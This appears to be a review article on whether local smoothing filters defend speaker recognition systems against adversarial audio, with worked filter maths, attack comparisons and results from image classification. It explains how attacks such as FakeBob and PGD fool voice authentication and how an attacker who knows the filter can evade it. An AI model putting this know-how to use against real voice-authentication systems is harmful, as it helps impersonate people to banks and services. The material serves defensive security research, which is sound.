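# Local smoothing as a defence against adversarial audio in speaker recognition

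## Speaker recognition and adversarial audio

Speaker recognition is the automatic identification of a person from their voice. Banks use it to check callers, device makers use it to give each user their own settings, and forensic examiners use it to compare recordings. In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) report that the Bank of Ireland's system handles about 11,000 calls a day.

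Speaker recognition systems share a weakness with image classifiers. An attacker can make the system mistake one speaker for another by adding a faint, carefully computed signal to a recording, while a human listener notices little or nothing. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, date the first successful attack of this kind to 2018. Local smoothing, one of the simplest proposed defences, replaces each value of the audio signal with an average or median of the values around it to try to remove what the attacker added. How well this works depends on how the system processes sound and how the attacker made the recording.

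### From recording to decision

A digital recording is a list of numbers, one per sample, that give the height of the sound wave. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second, and researchers who study attacks rescale the values to between -1 and 1.

Most systems cut the recording into short overlapping frames and compute acoustic features from each frame, rather than comparing these numbers directly. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the FakeBob attack, mostly used frames of 25 milliseconds that start 10 milliseconds apart. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame covers 400 samples and shares 240 of them with the next. The features, a few dozen per frame, describe how the sound's energy spreads over low and high frequencies. Filter-bank features give the energy in each of a set of frequency bands. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC) condense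 the logarithms of those energies into fewer numbers that capture the overall shape of the spectrum.

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that typically follow. The system adds each feature's rate of change over time and the rate at which that rate changes, which turns 24 coefficients per frame into 72. Cepstral mean and variance normalisation then shifts and rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread, which reduces the influence of the microphone and the room. Finally, a voice activity detector removes the frames that contain no speech. Some systems skip these steps. AudioNet, a neural network in the same study, takes only 32 filter-bank values per frame. The mapping from waveform to features is nonlinear, and a small change in the waveform can cause a large change in the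 features.

A trained model turns the whole sequence of frames, however long, into a single vector of a few hundred numbers, called the speaker embedding. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the embedding t = F(v) of a recording v at enrolment, and later accepts a new recording v′ if the distance between F(v′) and t is below a threshold. Many systems instead use a similarity score, where a higher number means a better match, and accept scores at or above a threshold θ. The score can be the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, or the output of probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical model that must be trained separately.

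### Tasks and errors

The same score S(x) serves three tasks.

- **Verification** checks a claimed identity. The system accepts the recording x if S(x) ≥ θ and otherwise rejects it.
- **Closed-set identification** picks the enrolled speaker with the highest score. It never rejects anyone, so a stranger always comes out as somebody.
- **Open-set identification** also picks the highest score, but rejects the recording if that score is below θ.

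An attacker on a closed-set system therefore only has to raise one speaker's score above the others, while on an open-set system that score must also exceed the threshold.

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' recordings that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of enrolled speakers' recordings that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. The equal error rate is their value when they are equal, and it is the usual one-number summary of a system's quality. In the FakeBob paper, Chen and colleagues tested one of the older systems on the open-set task. At a threshold of 0.091, it accepted 11.2% of impostors' recordings and rejected 4.2% of enrolled speakers' recordings. At a threshold of 0.103, both rates were about 5.8%.

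### Older and current models

That older system used a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a sum of bell curves fitted to the features of speech in general and then adapted to each enrolled speaker. The i-vector condensed such a description into one vector. The x-vector came from a neural network trained to tell speakers apart, and ECAPA-TDNN improved on that network partly by weighting its internal channels and combining features from several scales. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) give equal error rates of 8.8% for an i-vector system and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb1, a standard collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube.

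ECAPA-TDNN is still in everyday use in 2026, alongside newer networks. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured equal error rates of 1.25% for ECAPA-TDNN, 0.85% for CAM++, 0.70% for a 221-layer ResNet and 0.20% for SimAMResNet on 4,000 VoxCeleb1 trials. Other current systems replace the hand-designed features with the output of WavLM, a large network pre-trained on unlabelled speech. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.97% on the original VoxCeleb1 trial list when WavLM's output is fed into ECAPA-TDNN. General-purpose language models that accept audio did much worse when Thebaud and colleagues tested them. The best, a GPT-4o audio model, had an equal error rate of 22.6% on the same list. Kamel and colleagues note that specially tuned models of this kind have since narrowed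 the gap.

The FakeBob paper and the 2022 study both tested smoothing largely on GMM or i-vector systems. That was a fair choice in 2019, when the i-vector was still considered state of the art, but it means that some of the best-documented results concern systems a bank would be unlikely to install today.

### What makes a recording adversarial

Take a recording x and add a perturbation δ, a second signal of the same length. The sum x + δ is an adversarial recording if the system gets it wrong in the way the attacker wants, while the perturbation stays small. Most of the work on speakers defines "small" by a bound ε on every single sample:

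|δ(i)| ≤ ε for every sample i, with x(i) + δ(i) still between -1 and 1.

The usual choice is ε = 0.002. In ordinary 16-bit audio files, which have 32,768 steps on either side of zero, this means each sample can shift by about 65 steps. How loud the perturbation is relative to the speech varies between recordings, so papers also report the signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(P_x / P_δ), where P_x is the power of the original recording and P_δ that of the perturbation. For open-set identification, Chen and colleagues measured an average of about 31 decibels at ε = 0.002, which means the speech has about 1,400 times the power of the perturbation, or nearly 40 times its typical amplitude.

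They arrived at 0.002 by trying seven bounds on closed-set identification. Five of them show the trade-off:

| ε | i-vector: signal-to-noise ratio | i-vector: attack success rate | GMM: signal-to-noise ratio | GMM: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.0 dB | 100% | 16.7 dB | 100% |
| 0.01 | 16.2 dB | 100% | 19.1 dB | 100% |
| 0.005 | 21.8 dB | 100% | 22.3 dB | 100% |
| 0.002 | 30.2 dB | 99% | 29.3 dB | 99% |
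| 0.001 | 36.4 dB | 41% | 35.7 dB | 87% |

In an online listening test with 108 valid responses, participants reported noise in 20.2% of cases for adversarial recordings made at ε = 0.002, compared with 10.7% for untouched recordings. The figure rose to 84.8% for recordings made at ε = 0.1, which is strong enough to survive being played through a loudspeaker. A second test asked whether two recordings came from the same person. Listeners said yes for 54.6% of the pairs with an adversarial recording and 53.7% of the ordinary pairs. The first test is more informative, because people did poorly at the second even with clean speech.

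### The attacks

Three of the recurring attacks in this literature rely on the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each sample to push the system towards error.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each sample by ε in a single step, giving x + ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to within ε of the original. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the quietest perturbation that reaches a chosen level of success, and its standard form limits total energy instead of the change at each sample. A variant, CW∞, runs PGD with the Carlini-Wagner objective and keeps the bound ε.

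The other three attacks don't need access to the gradient. FakeBob estimates it by submitting 50 noisy copies of the recording at each step and using the scores to work out which direction helped. It also estimates the system's hidden threshold. SirenAttack uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far. Kenansville splits the signal into components and discards the weaker ones until the system's decision changes, and it requires only that decision.

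These attacks differ in when they stop, which may matter more for a defence than how loud they are. FakeBob and SirenAttack stop once they succeed, so they end close to the decision boundary, as does Kenansville. FGSM takes only one step. PGD and CW∞ run all their steps even if the first few have already flipped the decision.

For FakeBob and Carlini-Wagner the attacker can set the stopping point through the confidence κ. In verification, FakeBob minimises

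f(x) = max(θ − S(x), −κ).

The parameter κ sets how far above the threshold the attack tries to push the score. When κ = 0, the attack gains nothing by raising the score past the threshold. Because κ is in the same units as the system's score, a κ of 5 on one system is not comparable to a κ of 5 on another.

In their 2022 study, Chen and colleagues measured both properties on an i-vector system doing closed-set identification. The last column below gives the average amount by which the wrong speaker's score exceeded the right speaker's.

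| Attack | Signal-to-noise ratio | Lead past the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5 dB | 1.7 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 32.8 dB | 45.9 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 31.3 dB | 67.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 53.0 dB | 1.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 30.4 dB | 51.4 |
| FakeBob | 31.4 dB | 0.1 |
| SirenAttack | 31.0 dB | 0.1 |
| Kenansville | 8.7 dB | 2.8 |

FakeBob and the 100-step PGD attack are equally loud, but FakeBob's audio barely crosses the decision boundary, while PGD's ends up far beyond it. A slight disturbance could plausibly push FakeBob's audio back across, so stopping FakeBob at its default settings is little evidence that a defence would also stop PGD.

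### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit audio and look at the output. Kamel and colleagues reserve "black-box" for systems that return only a yes or no, and use "grey-box" when the attacker also sees scores. FakeBob needs scores, but most authors call it black-box, and the following sections use the same term. Hwang and colleagues point out that cloud services often send scores along with the decision, even where the user's screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected".

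Attacks also differ in whether they account for the defence. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker crafts the recording on the undefended system and then plays it to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker crafts it with the defence in place. This distinction is independent of how much the attacker knows about the speaker model, so someone may know every parameter of a bank's model and still be unaware that the bank filters the audio first. Lan and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks the minimum that a workable defence must offer. It is a low bar because an attacker who learns of the defence can craft a new recording against it.

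### Where these attacks stand now

Speaker recognition models have become more accurate but not more resistant to adversarial audio. Bai and colleagues ran white-box attacks on their four current models, and after 200 steps the equal error rates had risen from about 1% or less to around 80% in most cases, with average signal-to-noise ratios above 30 decibels. An equal error rate above 50% is worse than guessing, because impostors tend to score higher than the real speakers. FakeBob, a seven-year-old attack, still succeeded in 76.6% of attempts on ECAPA-TDNN, though its perturbations were more audible, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels.

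Kamel and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to March 2026, are sceptical about the practical danger of adversarial audio. White-box access to a commercial system is rare, black-box attacks can take thousands of queries that an operator might notice, and small perturbations often fail after passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone. They consider cloned voices the more pressing threat, since cloning requires only seconds of the victim's speech and no access to the model. The number of queries may be the weakest of these obstacles, because Hwang and colleagues got past a verification system in up to 91.65% of attempts with just 50 queries. However, their method synthesises new speech rather than hiding a perturbation in an existing recording.

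The loudspeaker problem is better documented. FakeBob recordings fooled an i-vector system every time when played from one metre away, but only 10% of the time from eight metres. The successful recordings needed ε = 0.05, which left the speech just 8 decibels louder than the perturbation. So quiet perturbations are mainly a danger where an attacker can submit a digital file, for instance through a programming interface or a tampered phone app. The FakeBob paper and the 2022 study both tested smoothing on digital files that had not been played through a loudspeaker.

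## How smoothing filters work and why they might remove a perturbation

Smoothing was used as a defence for images before it was applied to audio. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used the term "local smoothing" for filters that replace each pixel with a value computed from the pixels next to it. It contrasted these with non-local smoothing, which averages similar patches from a much larger area. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied local smoothing to speech recognition, where a sample's neighbours are the samples just before and after it.

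### Three filters

A smoothing filter slides a short window along the recording and computes a new value for the sample at the window's centre. Let x(i) be the i-th sample and k the kernel size, which is the number of samples in the window and is always odd. The window extends m = (k − 1)/2 samples to either side of the centre. The three common filters compute the new sample y(i) as follows.

Mean: y(i) = [x(i − m) + … + x(i) + … + x(i + m)] / k

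Median: y(i) = the middle value of x(i − m), …, x(i + m) after sorting

Gaussian: y(i) = w(−m)·x(i − m) + … + w(m)·x(i + m), with w(j) proportional to exp(−j²/2σ²)

The Gaussian weights add up to 1 and are largest at the centre of the window. They fall off towards the edges, faster when σ is smaller. According to *Moving Average Filters*, a chapter of The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, running a mean filter twice gives triangular weights, and after four or more passes the weights look like a Gaussian.

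In the FakeBob paper, Chen and colleagues named all three filters as forms of local smoothing but tested only the median. In their 2022 study, they tested the mean and the median with every odd kernel size from 3 to 21 and chose k = 17 for the mean and k = 7 for the median. At 16,000 samples a second, those windows last about 1.1 and 0.4 milliseconds, a small fraction of a 25-millisecond frame. Yang and colleagues define kernel size differently. They take K − 1 samples on each side, so their K = 4 is a window of seven samples, or k = 7 here.

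The mean and Gaussian filters are linear, so smoothing the sum x + δ is the same as smoothing the speech x and the perturbation δ separately and then adding them. These filters therefore have the same effect on a given perturbation whatever the speech is. The median filter is not linear, so its effect on the perturbation depends on the speech.

### A worked example

In the table's example, five speech samples rise in steps of 0.01, and the added perturbation alternates between +0.002 and −0.002, the usual bound. The filters have a kernel size of 3, so they need one neighbour on each side of a sample, and the table gives results only for the middle three.

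| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.0000 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0300 | 0.0400 |
| Perturbation | +0.0020 | −0.0020 | +0.0020 | −0.0020 | +0.0020 |
| Adversarial recording | 0.0020 | 0.0080 | 0.0220 | 0.0280 | 0.0420 |
| After the mean filter | – | 0.0107 | 0.0193 | 0.0307 | – |
| Difference from the speech | – | +0.0007 | −0.0007 | +0.0007 | – |
| After the median filter | – | 0.0080 | 0.0220 | 0.0280 | – |
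| Difference from the speech | – | −0.0020 | +0.0020 | −0.0020 | – |

For sample 2, the mean filter adds 0.002, 0.008 and 0.022 and divides by 3. The speech contributes 0.01, its original value, because the three speech samples lie on a straight line and their average equals the middle one. The perturbation contributes (0.002 − 0.002 + 0.002)/3, or about 0.0007. Two of the three values cancel, so a third of the perturbation is left, with its sign reversed.

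The median filter sorts the same three numbers and picks the middle one, 0.008. The numbers were already in rising order, so the filter leaves the middle sample unchanged and the whole perturbation survives.

A median filter leaves the perturbation intact wherever the speech rises or falls by more than 2ε per sample throughout the window. Neighbouring values of the perturbation can differ by at most 2ε, which is too little to change the order of the samples, so the median returns the centre sample. In *A theoretical analysis of the properties of median filters*, Gallagher and Wise (1981) proved that, in general, a signal must be locally monotone to pass through a median filter unchanged. They also proved that repeated median filtering eventually stops changing the signal, so further passes will not remove whatever is left.

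Speech often changes this fast. With ε = 0.002 the limit is a change of 0.004 per sample, and a 500 Hz tone at a tenth of full amplitude exceeds it for most of its cycle. If an attacker adds the alternating perturbation to such a tone, a median filter with k = 3 leaves about four-fifths of the samples unchanged. With k = 7 the share is smaller, because a longer window more often includes a peak or a trough, but it is still at least half.

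On gentler slopes, the error depends on how fast the speech climbs. If it climbs by d per sample and d is less than 2ε, the median with k = 3 leaves an error of |ε − d|. For d = 0.001 this is half the perturbation, and for d = 0.002 it is zero. On a flat stretch, where d = 0, the error is the full 0.002 again. The middle value of +0.002, −0.002 and +0.002 is +0.002, so the filter inverts the perturbation without shrinking it. This is not necessarily a failure, because an inverted perturbation may no longer push the score the way the attacker intended.

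The median filter works best on isolated spikes. At k = 3, it completely removes a single sample of 0.5 among zeros, while the mean spreads it over three samples of about 0.17. Xu and colleagues found median smoothing particularly effective against image attacks that make large changes to a few pixels. Attacks bounded by ε instead make small changes to nearly every sample.

Neither filter removes much of a perturbation that varies slowly. If the perturbation is a constant +0.002 instead of the alternating values in the table, the adversarial recording becomes 0.002, 0.012, 0.022, 0.032, 0.042. Both filters return 0.012, 0.022 and 0.032 for the middle samples, so the whole perturbation remains. For a 200 Hz perturbation, a mean filter with k = 3 keeps 99.8% of the amplitude, and even one with k = 17 keeps 93%.

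### What the mean filter does at each frequency

At 16,000 samples a second, a perturbation that alternates at every sample is a tone at 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency such a recording can hold. The mean filter's effect on other tones follows from one formula. With sampling rate F, it multiplies the amplitude of a tone of frequency f by

H(f) = sin(πfk/F) / (k · sin(πf/F)).

A negative value means the filter also inverts the tone. IEEE's *Average Filter Attenuation Modeling* notes that the first null, where H(f) reaches zero, lies at F/k. There the window holds exactly one cycle, and its positive and negative halves cancel. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the first null is at 5,333 Hz for k = 3, 2,286 Hz for k = 7 and 941 Hz for k = 17. The table gives the share of the amplitude that remains, ignoring the sign.

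| Frequency | k = 3 | k = 7 | k = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 500 Hz | 99% | 92% | 60% |
| 1,000 Hz | 95% | 72% | 6% |
| 2,000 Hz | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| 3,500 Hz | 46% | 22% | 7% |
| 8,000 Hz | 33% | 14% | 6% |

The mean filter starts to weaken speech at frequencies well below its first null, and above the null its response rises again. With k = 7, for example, more of a tone gets through at 3,500 Hz than at 2,000 Hz. The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing calls the mean an exceptionally good smoothing filter but an exceptionally bad low-pass filter. A Gaussian filter suppresses high frequencies more thoroughly. A median filter has no frequency response, because its effect on one tone depends on what else is in the signal.

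The mean filter smooths well because averaging k samples of white noise, in which each sample is random and unrelated to the next, divides the noise's typical amplitude by √k. This leaves 58% of the amplitude for k = 3, 38% for k = 7 and 24% for k = 17. According to the same textbook, no other linear filter removes more random noise while keeping edges equally sharp. The attacker computes each sample of an adversarial perturbation rather than drawing it at random, so the 1/√k rule holds only as far as the perturbation happens to resemble white noise.

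### Methods that resemble local smoothing

*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) lists smoothing alongside quantisation, compression, added noise and frequency filtering. These methods are meant for a defender who doesn't know how the attacker generated the perturbation, and they exploit different properties of it.

Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a factor q, independently of its neighbours. In their 2022 study, Chen and colleagues chose q = 512 on the 16-bit scale, where the usual perturbation bound of 0.002 is about 65 steps. A shift of 65 steps changes the rounded value only if the sample was already close to a rounding boundary, which is the case for roughly one sample in eight. Rounding removes the perturbation from the other samples, but where the shift crosses a boundary, it becomes a jump of 512 steps, about eight times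 its original size. Quantisation therefore relies on the perturbation being small, however fast it varies, whereas the effect of a mean filter depends only on how fast the perturbation varies.

Down-sampling, which the FakeBob paper calls audio squeezing, reduces the number of samples per second and then reconstructs the recording at the original rate. Yang and colleagues went from 16 kHz to 8 kHz and back, which discards everything above 4,000 Hz. A low-pass filter has much the same effect without changing the sampling rate, and its designer chooses the cutoff. The one in the 2022 study passes frequencies up to 4,000 Hz and blocks those above 4,500 Hz. A mean filter is a crude low-pass filter. With k = 7, it removes most of the signal at 2,000 Hz, which the 2022 study's filter passes, but still lets through some of the signal at 8,000 Hz.

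Randomised smoothing has little in common with local smoothing except the name. It adds random noise to many copies of a recording, runs the model on each copy and combines the outputs, for instance by majority vote. This smooths the model's decision across similar recordings, but the noise makes each copy rougher than the original. The 2022 study includes a simpler related method, audio turbulence, which adds random noise to the recording at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio.

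### The argument for smoothing and its weak points

The usual case for smoothing is short. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a paper on protecting speech from automatic transcription, introduces it as a sliding window that can easily eliminate small perturbations. The full argument needs five premises:

1. The perturbation is small.
2. It varies faster than the speech.
3. The filter removes more of it than of the traits that identify the speaker.
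4. What remains cannot carry the score past the threshold.
5. The attacker has not allowed for the filter.

A linear filter removes the same fraction of a small perturbation as of a large one. A median filter can remove less of a small one, because it leaves the perturbation intact wherever the speech waveform is steep enough, and the smaller the perturbation, the more of the waveform is steep enough. Feature extraction can also magnify a small perturbation, because most systems take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, and a logarithm responds to ratios. In a band where the speech is nearly silent, a perturbation of equal energy doubles the total, which raises the logarithm by as much as if both had been a thousand times stronger.

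There is decent evidence that perturbations extend to higher frequencies than speech. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) plots the energy of one perturbation, which is spread evenly over time and frequency, much like white noise. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020), which trained a neural network to generate perturbations, found energy at all frequencies but clearly the most between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz. Speech is weak in that region, so a perturbation stands out there even if it is no stronger than elsewhere. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) illustrates this for speech recognition.

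The perturbation can still have energy at low frequencies. If its energy is spread evenly up to 8,000 Hz, a quarter of it lies below 2,000 Hz, in the same range as much of the speech. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* also concluded that all frequencies were useful for the attack, so removing the highest ones need not disable it. An attacker could also design a smoother perturbation from the start. *FreeTalk* (2025), a tool that adds protective noise to recordings to prevent voice cloning, includes smoothing in its design. It applies a 5-point average to the noise to avoid abrupt changes between short time steps of the spectrum. The resulting noise need not be smooth from sample to sample, so it might not get past a waveform filter.

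Xu and colleagues require a filter of this kind to reverse the effect of the perturbation without significantly changing the model's predictions for ordinary inputs. These requirements conflict if the perturbation and the speaker's traits occupy the same frequencies, and there is reason to expect that they do. A gradient-based attack concentrates on the changes that most affect the score, and the score is most sensitive to the features the model uses to tell speakers apart. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* interprets the peak between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz as a sign that this band matters for recognising speakers.

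Speaker recognition systems can work without the highest frequencies. In *Feature Warping for Robust Speaker Verification*, Pelecanos and Sridharan used telephone speech between 300 and 3,200 Hz. However, a mean filter with k = 17 also weakens frequencies well within that range, leaving only 6% of the amplitude at 1,000 Hz.

**The margin.** How much of the perturbation the filter has to remove depends on how far past the threshold the attacker has pushed the score. Suppose the original recording scores D below the threshold and the attacker stops at a confidence of κ above it. The perturbation has then raised the score by D + κ. If smoothing leaves a fraction r of that rise and does not otherwise change the score, the recording falls back below the threshold only if

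r < D / (D + κ).

For κ = 0, any reduction is enough. For κ = D the filter has to remove more than half of the effect, and for κ = 4D more than four-fifths. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the amplitude and the perturbation resembles white noise, a mean filter with k = 7 leaves r = 0.38 and stops working once κ exceeds about 1.6 times D. Real scores don't respond so evenly, but a larger κ still requires the filter to remove more of the effect. The attacker chooses κ, but raising it requires a louder perturbation or more queries.

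**The attacker's knowledge.** Smoothing has no secret or random part, so anyone who knows the type of filter and the kernel size k can reproduce it exactly. In the 2022 study, Chen and colleagues class both the mean and the median as differentiable, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through them. The mean spreads the gradient at each output sample equally over the k inputs, while the median passes all of it to the input that supplied the middle value. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that succeeds after filtering, such as one that varies slowly enough to get through. The bound ε still applies and may make the attack harder, but a slow perturbation can use nearly all of it. Xu and colleagues used filters to detect attacks and did not propose a filter alone as a defence, because an attacker might exploit it.

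### Why a linear filter may change very little

There is a more basic objection to the mean and the Gaussian, which applies even if the attacker has never heard of the filter.

Let X(f) and Δ(f) be the spectra of the speech and the perturbation within one frame. Because the window is so much shorter than the frame, smoothing amounts, to a good approximation, to multiplying the frame's spectrum by H(f). The result is

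H(f)·X(f) + H(f)·Δ(f).

Smoothing weakens the perturbation and the speech at frequency f by the same factor, H(f), so the ratio of perturbation to speech, Δ(f)/X(f), doesn't change. This is true of any linear filter, at every frequency that it doesn't remove completely.

The overall signal-to-noise ratio can still improve. For example, if the voice is a single tone at 250 Hz and the perturbation is white noise, a mean filter with k = 7 keeps 98% of the tone's amplitude and 38% of the noise's. That is a gain of about 8 decibels, and a listener would hear less hiss. The gain comes entirely from reducing frequencies that contained noise but no voice, and the signal-to-noise ratio at 250 Hz does not change.

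What smoothing does change is the weight of each frequency relative to the others, and cepstral mean normalisation, which subtracts each feature's average over the recording, largely undoes such changes. Pelecanos and Sridharan worked through the case in which noise N joins the speech S and both then pass through a linear channel C, such as a telephone line. With a smoothing filter in place of the channel and a perturbation in place of the noise, this is the same problem. The logarithm of the energy in frequency band b is

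log E(b) = log Σ |(S + N)·C|² ≈ 2 log C(b) + log Σ |S + N|²,

where the sum runs over the frequencies in the band and C(b) is the channel's strength there. The approximation assumes that this strength is about the same across the band. Pelecanos and Sridharan go on to split the last term into separate energies for speech and noise, which requires the two to be independent. An attacker computes the perturbation from the speech, so that step would be doubtful here, but the argument doesn't need it.

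The filter has become a constant, 2 log C(b), added to the band's value in every frame. MFCC features are weighted sums of these logarithms, so each of them also shifts by a constant c. Westphal, in *The Use of Cepstral Means in Conversational Speech Recognition*, sets out what happens next. If a(t) is a feature of the unfiltered recording in frame t, the filtered recording gives a(t) + c. The average shifts by c as well, so subtracting it gives

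[a(t) + c] − [average of a + c] = a(t) − average of a.

The result is the same with and without the filter. Features that describe change over time lose the constant added by the filter even earlier, because it cancels when one frame is subtracted from another. Variance normalisation doesn't change the outcome either, because adding a constant doesn't alter the spread it divides by.

The cancellation is imperfect on real telephone lines. In Westphal's model, some of the noise is added to the signal after the channel, so the pauses between words do not shift with the speech. A smoothing filter is a simpler case because the speech, background noise and perturbation all pass through it.

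If this is right, a mean filter should have little effect on either genuine speakers or attacks. The 2022 study's results on the i-vector system, which normalises its features in this way, fit that prediction. A mean filter with k = 17 barely reduced benign accuracy, even though it strips out most of the signal above 900 Hz, and it gave no protection against PGD. The link to normalisation is an inference, though. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the high confidence of PGD's recordings, and both causes may contribute. Running the same attacks on the same model with normalisation switched off would test the link directly.

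The cancellation can't be complete, because the same filter did undo the attack in most recordings made with Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, which it couldn't have done if it had left the features unchanged. The most likely reason is that the filter's strength isn't constant within each band, as the argument assumes. With k = 17 there are eight nulls below 8,000 Hz, and the upper bands of a typical feature extractor are several hundred hertz wide, so H(f) varies a lot within them. Smoothing also lowers the energy of each frame, which could change which frames the voice activity detector discards. The resulting small disturbance could be enough to move a recording back across the decision boundary if it is only just past it, but not if it is far beyond it.

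The argument also applies only to systems that normalise their features. AudioNet does not, so the constant remains and shifts every feature by an amount that was absent from the model's training. Systems that feed the waveform directly into a network such as WavLM have no cepstral features to normalise, and the derivation supports no definite conclusion about them.

Unlike a mean filter, a median filter does not apply a fixed weight to each frequency. It leaves the perturbation untouched on one slope of the waveform and inverts it on the next flat stretch, so normalisation has no constant to subtract. The median filter therefore has a chance against strong attacks where the mean filter may not, but normalisation also can't repair the damage it does to genuine speech.

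## What smoothing achieved on images and in speech recognition

### Median smoothing on images

*Feature Squeezing* starts from the observation that an image holds far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker many ways to alter it. Xu and colleagues removed some of that detail, either by rounding each pixel to fewer values or by smoothing, and ran the classifier on the result. They used three standard image collections: MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). From each they took 100 images that the classifier recognised correctly and attacked them with up to eleven methods. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the rounding or smoothing.

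The table gives the classifier's accuracy with and without a median filter that covers a square of 2 × 2 pixels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, median | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, fewest pixels changed | 0% | 88% | 0% | 85% |
| Carlini-Wagner, least total energy | 0% | 87% | 10% | 81% |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest bound per pixel | 0% | 84% | 0% | 75% |
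| DeepFool | 2% | 83% | 11% | 72% |
| Basic iterative method | 8% | 56% | 0% | 28% |
| FGSM | 15% | 38% | 1% | 22% |

The filter undid most Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which search for the smallest change that succeeds. It was much less effective against FGSM and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. These two attacks matter most for speaker recognition, because PGD is the basic iterative method with a random starting point. A larger window helped a little. On ImageNet, a 3 × 3 median filter raised accuracy against the basic iterative method to 41% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 62.1%.

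Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and the basic iterative method survived because they make larger changes. That fits their measurements for FGSM, but not for the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, where its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.012 for the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the same quantity. A likelier reason is that the basic iterative method, like PGD, keeps changing the image after the classifier has been fooled. Xu and colleagues tuned all the attacks to fool the classifier with high confidence, so Carlini-Wagner also went past that point, but not as far.

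In a short companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the three Carlini-Wagner attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 2 × 2 median filter cut the success rate of targeted attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier recognised 66% to 71% of the attacked images after smoothing, compared with 73% of smoothed images that had not been attacked. Xu and colleagues pointed out that these attacks are known for changing images as little as possible, and that a simple filter is so effective against them because the changes are so small.

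The note left out attackers who know about the filter because adapting to it seemed difficult. The main paper, more cautiously, offered no guarantee against such attackers and gave an example of how one could exploit the rounding filter, which turns every pixel either black or white. An attacker can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, so that the picture looks uniformly grey, and the filter then turns it into whichever black-and-white image the attacker chose.

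### Putting the filter inside the attack

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tried the same thing with the median filter. They used an attack of the Carlini-Wagner type, which minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y).

The first term is the squared distance between the altered image x′ and the original x. The second is a penalty J that shrinks as the classifier F moves towards the wrong answer, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. He et al. made the median filter part of F, so at every step they were searching for a change that would still fool the classifier after smoothing.

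The attack succeeded on every image tested. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average distortion of 0.205 with a 2 × 2 median filter and 0.214 with no filter. Distortion is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. On MNIST, the attack needed 1.29 with a 3 × 3 median and 1.38 without a filter. Only filters with a side of two pixels increased the distortion needed, and the 2 × 2 median on MNIST raised it by just 14%, to 1.57.

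A 5 × 5 median filter made the attack easier, which then needed an average distortion of only 0.61. The pen strokes in MNIST are a few pixels wide, so a window that size probably erases parts of the digit and lowers the classifier's confidence even before any attack. Widening the window in response to a stronger attack may therefore weaken the defence.

Xu and colleagues had recommended using filters as detectors, which compare the classifier's output before and after filtering and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. Attacks by He and colleagues evaded a detector that combined rounding with the median filter, again on every image. On MNIST the attacks needed an average distortion of 4.76, mostly because of the rounding to black and white, which took 3.86 to evade on its own.

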